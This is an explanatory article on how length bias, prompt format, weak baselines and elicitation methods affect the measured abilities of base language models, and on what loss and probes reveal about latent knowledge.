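Here θ is the model's general advantage over the baseline, ΔL is the difference in length and σ is the standard deviation of that difference. The last term accounts for the difficulty of instruction x. The tanh function levels off, so a huge difference in length counts for little more than a large one. After fitting the formula to the judge's choices, the researchers removed the length term and averaged the predictions. The baseline model's score then ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%, and the ranking of models agreed better with people's votes on the website Chatbot Arena.

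The correction removes credit for length whether or not the extra words were useful. It can therefore show that a gain isn't due only to length, but it doesn't measure how many correct facts an answer added.

Training can build the same preference into a model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model learns to predict which of two answers people prefer, and the language model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way on three sets of preferences. On WebGPT, a set of questions with human preferences, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens. Among answers of similar length, only 2% of the gain in reward remained, compared with 53% for technical questions from Stack Exchange.

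Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that scored answers only by length. On WebGPT, simulated human raters preferred the resulting model's answers to the starting model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% after ordinary training. The resulting model's answers averaged 118 tokens. Picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave a higher average, 141 tokens, but won only 48% of comparisons, so the training must have changed more than length. They suggest that a penalty for drifting from the starting model kept the trained model from padding its answers with repetition and led it to write more descriptively.

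More recent work finds the same preference in other settings. *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a test of speech models, reports a length bias of 17.3% in judge models and 12.9% in people. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) examines judges of answers about images and defines length bias as

accuracy when the better answer is longer − accuracy when it is shorter

It also measured how the judges' accuracy varied with the share of pairs in which the more informative answer was wrong. The judges were right more than 65% of the time when that share was 32%, but did only slightly better than chance when it was 50%.

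Longer answers are harder to judge on some tasks but not on others. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) found that on three of its six datasets, judges generally became less accurate as outputs got longer, but on another, some judges became more accurate. A tester therefore can't apply the same correction to every task.

Fine-tuning can also improve a model's style without adding much knowledge. In 2023, Gudibande and colleagues fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters found the models' answers competitive with ChatGPT's, but the models improved much less on tests of factual accuracy. The raters had apparently rewarded a confident, well-organised style. A base model that copies the style of full demonstrations could be rated more highly for the same reason.

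### What the extra words contain

Poddar, Koley and colleagues (2025), in *Brevity is the soul of sustainability*, looked at what long answers consist of. They gave 12 models questions with mostly factual answers, and most of the models wrote several times as much as the reference answers. Two of the researchers then marked up 500 answers:

| Kind of text | Share of the answers (%) |
|---|---|
| The minimal answer | 42 |
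| Additional helpful information | 21 |
| Irrelevant text | 18 |
| Reasoning and explanation | 11.5 |
| Conversational phrases | 5.2 |

About a third of the text was therefore added information or explanation, which is what a terse answer lacks. Nearly a quarter was irrelevant or conversational. The researchers did not check whether the minimal answers were correct, so these shares describe the text's purpose but not its accuracy.

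A prompt that asked only for the minimal answer cut length by up to 88% and raised the quality score. However, that score measured overlap with reference answers that were mostly short, so it was biased towards short replies, much as some judge models are biased towards long ones.

### Scores that are harder to raise with length

The simplest control is a task whose answer can be checked exactly, such as a number or a program that must pass tests. A longer answer then scores higher only if the extra words help the model reach the result. But this control can't measure the quality of an explanation, and an automatic grader may fail to find the result in an untidy reply.

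Another control gives both set-ups the same number of tokens. A tester can cut every answer to the same length, as Wang, Dravid and colleagues did in their tests of the "Okay" cue, or let the terse set-up make several attempts for each long answer. Cutting answers can be unfair to a model that starts with pleasantries. In about 19% of the answers Poddar and colleagues marked up, the minimal answer did not come at the beginning.

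For explanations, the most informative method is to check each claim separately. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, describe a program called BAFE that works in three steps:

1. A language model splits the answer into atomic facts, short statements that each contain one piece of information.
2. It compares each fact with a Wikipedia page.
3. If the page doesn't support a fact, the program rewrites the fact so that it makes sense on its own, searches Google once and checks it against the results. A fact that fails both checks counts as an error.

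On 786 facts from biographies, BAFE agreed with the majority of three human checkers 89.3% of the time. An earlier method, FActScore, agreed only 70.0% of the time because it relied on a single Wikipedia page. For example, it would mark a true statement about a film's director as wrong if the page about one of the film's actors didn't mention it. This may especially penalize full answers, because added details are less likely to be on the main page.

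### Coverage and precision

Precision is the share of claims that are correct. Precision alone favours short answers, because a model that states one safe fact scores 100%. A fair comparison also needs coverage, the share of the relevant facts that the answer includes. In an invented example, a good explanation of geothermal energy would contain 20 facts. The long answer below repeats the three facts in the short one and adds nine claims.

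| | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 3 | 12 |
| Correct claims | 3 | 9 |
| Precision | 3/3 = 100% | 9/12 = 75% |
| Coverage | 3/20 = 15% | 9/20 = 45% |

The long answer makes nine correct claims and three wrong ones, while the short answer makes three claims, all correct. Which is better depends on how heavily errors are penalized. If each correct claim earns one point and each wrong one loses two, both answers score 3. With a larger penalty, which one might want for medical advice, the short answer scores higher.

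If the prompt didn't supply the six extra facts, the short answer probably understated what the model could say. This evidence is stronger when the facts are harder to guess. Someone guessing at nine true-or-false statements would get at least six right about a quarter of the time, but would almost never guess six dates correctly. The example doesn't show that the model can distinguish its six correct additions from its three errors, which was the objection in the debate about health advice. It also doesn't show that the model lacks the 11 facts missing from both answers, since another prompt might bring some of them out.

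Real losses of precision can be much smaller. Zhao, Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people. Precision fell from 94.5% when they asked for 100 words to 90.5% when they asked for 500. If the number of claims grew in proportion to length, the longer biographies contained nearly five times as many correct facts.

The researchers tested three explanations for the drop. To see whether early mistakes cause later ones, they replaced a correct fact in the first sentence with a false one, such as a wrong date of birth. The rest of the biography was just as accurate. To see whether a long preceding text causes errors, they varied the length of the section before the one on the person's career. The career section's precision stayed close to 92.5%.

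The third explanation was that the model runs out of reliable facts. When the researchers asked for 400 words on one part of a person's life, precision was 2 to 3 points lower than when they asked for 200 words on each of two parts. Both conditions covered the same topics, with equal space for each. The result supports this explanation, although the test used GPT-4o, a tuned model, and a base model might behave differently. Precision that falls steeply as answers get longer may therefore indicate that the model is near the limit of its knowledge.

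### When shorter answers score higher

A default set-up can also understate a model's ability by letting it write too much. Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, tested 31 models, most of them tuned, on 1,485 standard problems. On 115 of these, models with up to 10 billion parameters did better than those with about 70 billion or more. Hakim then gave these 115 problems to three small and four larger models, varying the instructions. One prompt asked for brief answers, with fewer than 50 words on mathematics problems and a letter and one sentence on multiple-choice questions.

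| Prompt | Small models, correct (%) | Large models, correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.4 | 40.2 |
| Brief | 81.3 | 66.5 |

When Hakim asked for the answer alone, the large models scored 61.7%, so a little reasoning helped. On GSM8K math problems, the large models went from 13.1 points behind the small ones to 7.7 points ahead. They also overtook the small models on MMLU science questions, but not on BoolQ, a reading comprehension test.

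Hakim concludes that long answers had hidden the large models' greater ability by introducing errors. The direction of the result is plausible, but the effect is probably smaller than the study found. Hakim chose the 115 problems because the small models had done better on them, and part of that lead was probably luck, so almost any new prompt would have narrowed it. The reversals also depend on only 13 GSM8K problems and 11 from MMLU.

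The brief prompts changed the answer format as well as the length. The ordinary multiple-choice prompt didn't ask for a letter, and the scoring program marked an answer wrong if it couldn't find a letter. BoolQ's ordinary prompt already asked for only "Yes" or "No", and there the brief prompt did not narrow the gap. Hakim argues that reading comprehension needs more elaboration, but the clearer answer format may account for some of the gains elsewhere. Hakim checked 200 random answers by hand and found that the program had read 98.5% of them correctly, but unreadable answers may be more common on problems that large models tend to fail.

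Even so, an instruction about length changed which models scored higher on some problems. A tester who wants a model's best performance should therefore try both shorter and longer answers.

### Looking for information inside the model

With all these methods, researchers judge the text a model writes. They can also train a probe, a simple classifier, on the model's internal states, the numbers it computes while processing text. A probe might, for instance, be trained to separate true statements from false ones. If it also works on statements outside its training set, the states contain information about truth, whatever the model answers.

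Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared probes with answers in six base models and their post-trained versions. One test used 748 pairs of negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", and asked whether each was true or false. Another used statements about diverse facts. Laubrock measured how well each model separated true from false statements with

d′ = √2 · z(AUC)

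AUC is the chance that a random true statement gets a higher score than a random false one, and z converts this chance to a scale on which guessing is 0. A negative d′ means that false statements tend to score higher, and the maximum here is 4.54. These are the results for two of the models:

| Statements | Model | Probe, base model | Answers, base model | Answers, post-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
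| Negated | OLMo 2 7B | 4.54 | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Negated | Apertus 1.5 8B | 4.54 | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| Diverse facts | OLMo 2 7B | 2.15 | 1.79 | 1.84 |
| Diverse facts | Apertus 1.5 8B | 1.95 | 1.41 | 1.68 |

For the negated statements, the probes separated true from false perfectly, while one base model's answers barely distinguished them and the other's tended to get them backwards. Post-training fixed most or all of this. For the diverse facts, the base models' answers were already nearly as accurate as the probes, so post-training had much less unused information to bring out. The two tests thus distinguish cases where a model has information but doesn't use it from cases where it lacks the information. Not all base models had trouble with the negated statements, since the base versions of Qwen3 and OLMo 3 already judged them perfectly.

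A successful probe shows that a classifier can extract the information, but not that the model uses it. Because the probe learns from correct labels, it may pick up a pattern that plays no part in the model's answers. In another of Laubrock's tests, probes could tell short chat messages written by people from those written by AI with a median d′ of 1.35, but a classifier that used only word frequencies, with no language model, reached 1.73. Since the simpler method did better, the probes' success doesn't show that the model had any special understanding of authorship.

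Researchers can get stronger evidence by changing a model's internal states. Laubrock copied states from the fine-tuned models into the base models, halfway through the network and only at the words after the negated statement. In a subset of 300 pairs, this raised d′ from 0.63 to 3.26 in OLMo 2 and from −0.87 to 4.15 in Apertus. The later layers of the base models could therefore turn suitable states into correct answers. But those states came from the fine-tuned models, so the result doesn't show that a prompt alone could have produced them in the base models.

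Recognising a true statement is also easier than producing one. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, studied this difference with about 1,700 factual questions, such as who wrote a book or which company made a vehicle. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question from three tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and added the right answer if it hadn't appeared. Their measure of knowledge is the share of pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect answer, in which the correct one gets the higher score:

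K = pairs in the right order / all pairs

The paper calculated K with scores from the model's output probabilities, from its rating of whether an answer was true, and from a probe. On average, K was 40% higher with the probe's scores than with the best of the other scores.

One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares part of its name with a BMW engine. Google's Gemma 2 gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" only 0.012. Pairing each of the two correct candidates with each of the four incorrect ones gave eight pairs, and the output probabilities ranked three of them correctly. The probe ranked all eight correctly, even though a short answer of "BMW" would have suggested that the model simply didn't know.

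### Signs that the model doesn't know

If a model's answers are wrong however it is prompted, that is one sign that it doesn't know the topic. When an encyclopedia heading, full demonstrations and a good cue all produce long answers with false details, the prompt format was probably not the problem. The evidence is stronger if the same prompts produce correct detail on similar topics, which shows that the prompts work. It is weaker if the tester tried only a few kinds of prompt, since worked examples helped Llama-3.1-8B with mathematics when no opening word did.

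Another sign is that more sampling improves results no more than guessing would. If none of 1,000 independent answers is correct, the chance of a correct answer on each attempt is probably below 0.3%. This limit applies only to the tester's prompt and temperature.

The third sign is a low probability for the correct answer. A tester has to compare it with wrong answers of the same kind and similar length, since any long answer has a low total probability. Wording also matters, because a model may give "NYC" a high probability and "New York City" a low one. Even when the correct answer is much less probable than the wrong ones, the model may only be failing to use what it has learned, as with the Volvo bus.

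Gekhman and colleagues' results give a rough idea of how often the last two signs mislead. For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. For 7.2% of all questions, no sample was correct and the right answer had a probability below 1%, but the probe still ranked it above every wrong candidate. That is about one in eight of the questions where every sample was wrong. For most of the others, neither the samples nor the probe gave a clear sign that the model knew the answer, although a better probe might have found more.

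## What the gap means for testing a model's abilities

If a better prompt, more samples or a little training would raise a test score, that score is a lower bound on the model's ability. The model may be able to do much better. For example, a short fixed opening raised Olmo-3-7B's MATH-500 score from 42% to 78%.

### Lower and upper bounds

Let A(s) again be the score under set-up s. Let B be a budget of expertise, data and computing power, and A*(B) the best score that anyone could get within it. Then

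A(s) ≤ A*(B) for every set-up s within the budget

A measured score partly reflects luck. On a test with four options per question, guessing gives 25% on average. A model that scores 40% and guesses whenever it doesn't know the answer knows only about 20% of the answers, since (0.40 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.20. Scores on smaller tests also have more random error. A score near 50% has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points on a test with 1,000 questions, but about 18 points on the 30 problems from a single year's AIME. Questions that were in the training text can also inflate a score.

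An upper bound is a claim that no set-up within the budget would score above a certain level. Failed attempts can't prove this, because there is always another set-up to try. For example, a tester who had tried only opening words on Llama-3.1-8B would have missed the improvement from worked problems and set the bound far too low.

A convincing upper bound therefore needs several kinds of evidence. The tester should state the budget and put in at least as much effort as the people who might later use the model. Scores should have stopped rising under several kinds of help, and the same methods should recover most of an ability deliberately hidden in another model. Even then, the tester should add a margin for methods not yet invented.

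In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out that reinforcement learning can't improve a model that never samples a correct answer, because there is nothing to reward. If a model never answers a set of questions correctly over many attempts, that is good evidence that reinforcement learning would fail on them. Fine-tuning on written solutions could still work, since it supplies the correct answers.

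### Tests that need no free answer

The two standard ways to get useful scores from base models are to put demonstrations in the prompt and to have the model choose among given options instead of writing an answer. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) combines the two in a standard for ten multiple-choice tests. Every prompt starts with five demonstrations, which the researchers picked by hand so that the correct answers were spread evenly over the answer letters.

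One of their examples asks what Earth's core is mostly made of, and the options are basalt, iron, magma and quartz. There are two ways to present such a question:

- In the **multiple-choice format**, the prompt lists the options with letters, and the program compares the model's probabilities for A, B, C and D.
- In the **completion format**, the prompt contains only the question. The program puts each option in turn after "Answer:" and compares how probable the model finds them.

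The model doesn't compose an answer in either format, so a habit of answering briefly can't lower its score.

The completion format has a length problem of its own, because longer options have lower total probabilities. One correction divides the logarithm of the probability by the number of characters. Another compares the option's probability with and without the question:

score(a) = log [ P(a | question and "Answer:") / P(a | "Answer:") ]

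This is the rule that Li and colleagues used to discourage dull replies, with λ set to 1. It helps when the right option is an unusual phrase such as "Whirlpool bath", which a model would rarely write in answer to any question. For all 15 base models tested, dividing by the number of characters gave the best score on HellaSwag, but comparing the two probabilities gave the best score on OpenBookQA.

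The choice of format can change a score more than the choice of model. These are the percentages of correct answers on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. The first two models had 25 demonstrations and the third had five.

| Base model | Completion format | Multiple-choice format |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 59.4 | 67.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 60.2 | 78.6 |
| Llama-3-70B | 69.0 | 93.7 |

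The first two models look equally good in the completion format but are 11 points apart in the multiple-choice format. The completion format probably lowers strong models' scores because the options never appear side by side.

Weak models show the opposite pattern. On ARC-Challenge, the eight weakest of the 15 models scored close to chance in the multiple-choice format but above chance in the completion format. Gu and colleagues therefore test every model in both formats and keep the better score. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) follows the same rule. Keeping the better score inflates results only a little by chance, because there are only two formats and usually a thousand or more questions.

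### Practice with the test format

Gu and colleagues also tested one model, OLMo-7B-0424, throughout pretraining on MMLU, a set of exam questions on 57 subjects. Until the model had been trained on about 400 billion tokens, its multiple-choice score stayed at chance, although its completion score already showed some knowledge of the answers. The multiple-choice score then rose and overtook the completion score. Someone who saw only the multiple-choice score might have concluded that the model had suddenly learned the subjects, when much of the change came from learning to use the answer letters.

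*Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024) reports a similar result for OLMo 7B. The model did better on analogies, and improved earlier in training, when it chose an answer than when it produced one. It also predicted words better when the researchers read its probabilities directly than when they asked it about the next word. Still, producing an analogy takes more than recognising one, so a model that passes only the easier test may lack part of the skill as well as practice with the format.

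Practice can also distort comparisons between models from different developers if one developer's training text contained many exam-style questions and another's did not. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) cites a 2024 paper by Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt on this problem, which they call training on the test task. A tester can check for it by fine-tuning both models on the same practice questions, in the same format, before the test. If their scores then match, the original difference probably came from practice.

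Demonstrations are easier to provide than other forms of practice, but they don't always help. Munjal and colleagues measured how often the base version of Qwen3-8B solved a problem in at least one of 20 attempts. Demonstrations raised this from 52% to 72% on medical calculations and lowered it from 98% to 93% on grade-school mathematics. A test that always uses demonstrations, or never does, would therefore understate the model's ability on one of the two tasks.

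### How a weak baseline distorts conclusions

Researchers usually judge a training method by comparing scores before and after. If they test the untrained model badly, they credit the method with improvements that a better prompt would have produced.

Liu and colleagues showed how large this error can be by testing two base models, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, under four prompts. Alibaba had pretrained both models on extra mathematical text. The R1 template, which DeepSeek had used to train a reasoning model, describes an assistant that thinks between special tags before answering. The Qwen template uses a chat format and asks for step-by-step reasoning. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers on five mathematics tests.

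| Prompt | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| R1 template | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| Four demonstrations | 19.7 | 23.8 |
| Qwen template | 24.2 | 26.5 |
| The question alone | 33.1 | 38.2 |

The 7-billion-parameter model appears to have no mathematical ability with one prompt and considerable ability with another. Liu and colleagues suspect that its pretraining text included questions joined directly to their answers, which would lead it to continue a bare question with a solution. But the best prompt depends on the model. The Llama and DeepSeek base models they tested were more likely to answer a question when it was in the R1 template.

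The researchers then trained the smaller model with reinforcement learning under three of these prompts. With suitable training questions, it reached about 40% each time. Compared with the starting scores in the table, that was a gain of about 32 points with the R1 template, 16 with the Qwen template and 7 with the question alone. Three papers could therefore report very different gains for equally good trained models. A template doesn't change the network, so it would be more accurate to say that it hides an ability than to say, as Liu and colleagues do, that it destroys the ability and training rebuilds it.

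The effect of the training questions also suggests that the model already had much of the ability. With the Qwen template, training on easy grade-school problems worked best and nearly doubled accuracy on the harder tests. Easy problems are unlikely to have taught the model competition mathematics. But reinforcement learning barely improved another base model, Llama-3.2-3B, until it had further pretraining on mathematical text, so a better prompt alone would probably not have been enough for that model.

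Longer answers after training aren't good evidence of new ability. GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, divides each answer's reward or penalty by the number of tokens in the answer. Each token in a wrong 1,000-token answer therefore gets a tenth of the penalty it would get in a wrong 100-token answer, which pushes the model towards long wrong answers. When Liu and colleagues removed this division and a second adjustment, wrong answers became much shorter and accuracy stayed about the same.

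In a 2025 critique, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked the baselines in seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning. They compared each paper's score for the untrained model with scores from the model's developer or from a separate study of standardised tests. In most of the papers, the baseline was much too low. In several, the trained model scored lower than the untrained model did when tested properly. The likely causes included an unsuitable prompt format or temperature, a tight output limit, and a program that failed to find the answer in the model's output.

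One of the seven, *Spurious Rewards*, reported that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, from about 49% to about 70%. Liu and colleagues got 69.0% from the same base model without training, by giving it only the question. A better prompt could therefore have produced nearly all of the gain from random rewards. Training with correct rewards raised the score by 28.8 points to about 78%, which is about nine points higher than the base model scored with only the question.

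Chandak and colleagues didn't retest the trained models, which weakens their critique. Better settings might have raised those scores too, leaving some of the reported gains intact. The critique shows that most of these papers hadn't established how much their methods helped, but it doesn't show that the methods did nothing. To settle such questions, Chandak and colleagues ask researchers to publish their trained models and every answer behind the reported scores.

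Trying several prompt formats before testing a model is a basic precaution that takes little effort. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) tried three before its main experiments and used the one that performed best, which was again the question alone.

### What published studies report

Readers can allow for a weak set-up only if the study describes it. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited 18,574 papers that tested language models in fields such as medicine, law and programming. They used a language model to extract details of each study's set-up. The table covers the 4,766 papers they had in full and shows how many reported each detail, counting only papers to which it applied.

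| Detail of the test | Papers that report it (%) |
|---|---|
| Prompting strategy | 71.9 |
| Whether the model's reasoning mode was on | 21.2 |
| Date of the test | 18.4 |
| Whether the model could use tools | 5.6 |
| Every applicable setting | 1.2 |

Despite these omissions, about half of the abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general rather than about the models tested. Someone who reads that "AI fails at diagnosis" often can't tell whether a different setup might have succeeded.

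The audit also measured how far the tested models lagged behind the best available ones. The median gap was 10.45 points on an index from the research organisation Epoch AI, on which GPT-5 scores 150. That figure assumes tests without a date took place 180 days before publication. Among the 746 papers with a usable date, the median gap was 3.5 points. The figures on reporting are more reliable because they don't depend on the assumption about dates.

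Gringras and Salahshoor use a programming test to illustrate how omissions might add up. A strong model scored 80.8% on the test, and they estimate that nine successive downgrades, such as removing tools, would lower the score to 9.9%. But they measured only three of the nine steps on that test, and each of those also involved switching to an older model, so the example gives little evidence of how much elicitation alone matters. They also didn't rerun any of the audited studies, so they can't say how many of the conclusions would change.

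METR, a research nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, found in 2024 that for some agentic tasks, differences in elicitation mattered much more than differences between model versions. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that runs similar tests, treats any single benchmark result as a snapshot and looks at the trend across models and set-ups. Apollo Research, another such evaluator, uses the term "evals gap" for the difference between what a model can do and what it does for a naive tester.

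On these views, testers should publish the elicitation method with every score and repeat important tests when better methods appear. Studies of base models need to report more than studies of assistants do, including the stopping rule and the multiple-choice format, because either can change the result.

### Prediction loss as a measure

Prediction loss, which pretraining minimises, avoids many of these choices because it needs no answer at all. For a text of N tokens that the model has never seen, it is

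L = −(1/N) Σ log p(x_n | x_1, …, x_{n−1}), summed over n = 1, …, N

Perplexity is the exponential of this loss, so developers also call the loss log-perplexity. Measuring the loss doesn't require a demonstration, a stopping rule or a grader, and a model's habit of answering briefly doesn't count against it.

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that this measure serve as a basis for shared safety standards. He said that publishing OpenAI's figures gave competitors a clearer view of its position, but that the need for shared safety measures was urgent enough to outweigh this concern (as quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

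In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated for METR that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same unseen text from OpenAI's codebase. If the logarithms are natural, the typical probability a model assigns to the correct next token had been rising by about 2% a year and is now rising by about 17% a year.

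In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in reply. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees drawbacks in using it to set limits on AI development.

Loss doesn't directly measure task ability because it averages over every token, while a few tokens may decide whether an answer is right. Suppose a 1,000-token solution depends on five of its tokens, and the model's probability of getting each one right rises from 0.5 to 0.95. The chance of getting all five right rises from 3% to 77%, but the average loss falls by less than 0.005 bits per token. Slightly better predictions of punctuation could lower the loss by the same amount without helping the model solve anything.

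The result also depends on the text, since a model that predicts OpenAI's code well may know little about geothermal energy. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) couldn't compare their models by loss on a fixed text because they had trained them on different collections. They used the OLMES tests instead, which gave noisier results. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that OpenAI's and Anthropic's loss figures also use different data and units, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable.

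Even when loss predicts a task score, the score still depends on how the ability is elicited. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) compared versions of OpenLLaMA, an open model in three sizes, from different points in training. Models with the same loss performed similarly whatever their size, but fine-tuning changed the loss at which an ability first appeared. On CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatical, fully fine-tuned models already showed the ability at the earliest point tested. Models with the same loss can therefore score near chance when prompted with demonstrations but much better after fine-tuning.

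Pretraining loss also doesn't measure the effects of post-training. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, a difference due largely to reinforcement learning. The comparison doesn't show how much of o3's additional capability was already latent in the base model and how much was new.

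METR researchers have suggested another reason for a mismatch. OpenAI's loss has improved much faster since early 2026, but two capability indices have not sped up in the same way. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), the researchers hypothesize that models differ in how well they use multiple output tokens. This would make sense, because loss measures one prediction at a time, always after the real preceding text. The model therefore can't write out its own steps before answering, which the "Okay" cue encouraged it to do.

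A tester who wants a measure between loss and a full test can compute loss on only the correct answer to a question. The completion format does nearly the same, and has the advantage of also comparing the correct answer with wrong ones.

### A reporting scheme

Since no single score describes a base model's ability, a study could report several, along with the help and resources each one required. The invented figures in this example describe a base model's results on 1,000 questions whose answers a program can check.

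| Set-up | Help | Cost | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default prompt | The question and "Answer:" | 150 tokens per question | 31 |
| Demonstrations | Five worked examples on other topics | 1,500 more prompt tokens per question | 52 |
| Best cue | The best of 20 openings on 100 separate questions | 1.2 million tokens for the search, then 600 per question | 58 |
| Many samples | 64 attempts with the best cue, and credit if any is right | 38,400 tokens per question | 83 |
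| Light fine-tuning | 500 examples on other topics | Two hours on one graphics processor, then 600 tokens per question | 66 |

The elicitation gap for a single answer is 66 − 31 = 35 points. The pass@64 score doesn't belong in that subtraction because it assumes that somebody can recognise the correct answer among the 64 samples. It does show that the model can produce correct answers to many of the questions still unsolved after fine-tuning.

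The study should also give the temperature, stopping rule, output limit and grading method, and state whether the researchers chose each set-up using separate questions. They could report the length of the help in bits, as in Vergara-Browne and colleagues' measure of task complexity, to compare the amount of help more exactly. Two models being compared should get the same amount of help, but not necessarily the same prompt, because a template that suits only one of them could decide the result.

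### Who needs which score

People who use a model as provided need to know its default score. If a product gives five-word answers, it matters little to its users that a researcher could get five paragraphs from the same model. The default test for these users should use the same prompt and settings as the product.

A developer choosing a base model for post-training should pay most attention to the score after light fine-tuning, since that is closest to what they plan to do. The default score could lead to the wrong choice if one model had been trained on more text in the test's format. A researcher who wants to know what a training method adds should compare the trained model with the model before that training, in its best set-up, and choose the trained model's prompt just as carefully.

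A risk assessor needs to know the best performance that other people could get from the model, which depends on their access to it. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can fine-tune the model, so the assessor has to include fine-tuning in the budget. If people can only send prompts, the scores for demonstrations and repeated sampling matter more, as do the scores for cues if the service lets users start the model's answer. The score for many samples is especially important where an attacker can check results automatically, for example by running a program to see whether it works.

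The assessor also needs an upper bound, and none of the five scores provides one. Suppose the model in the example would be dangerous if it could answer 70% of the questions in a single attempt. The default score of 31% would make it look safe. The fine-tuned score of 66% is also below the limit, but a slightly better prompt or a few hundred more examples could raise it above 70%.
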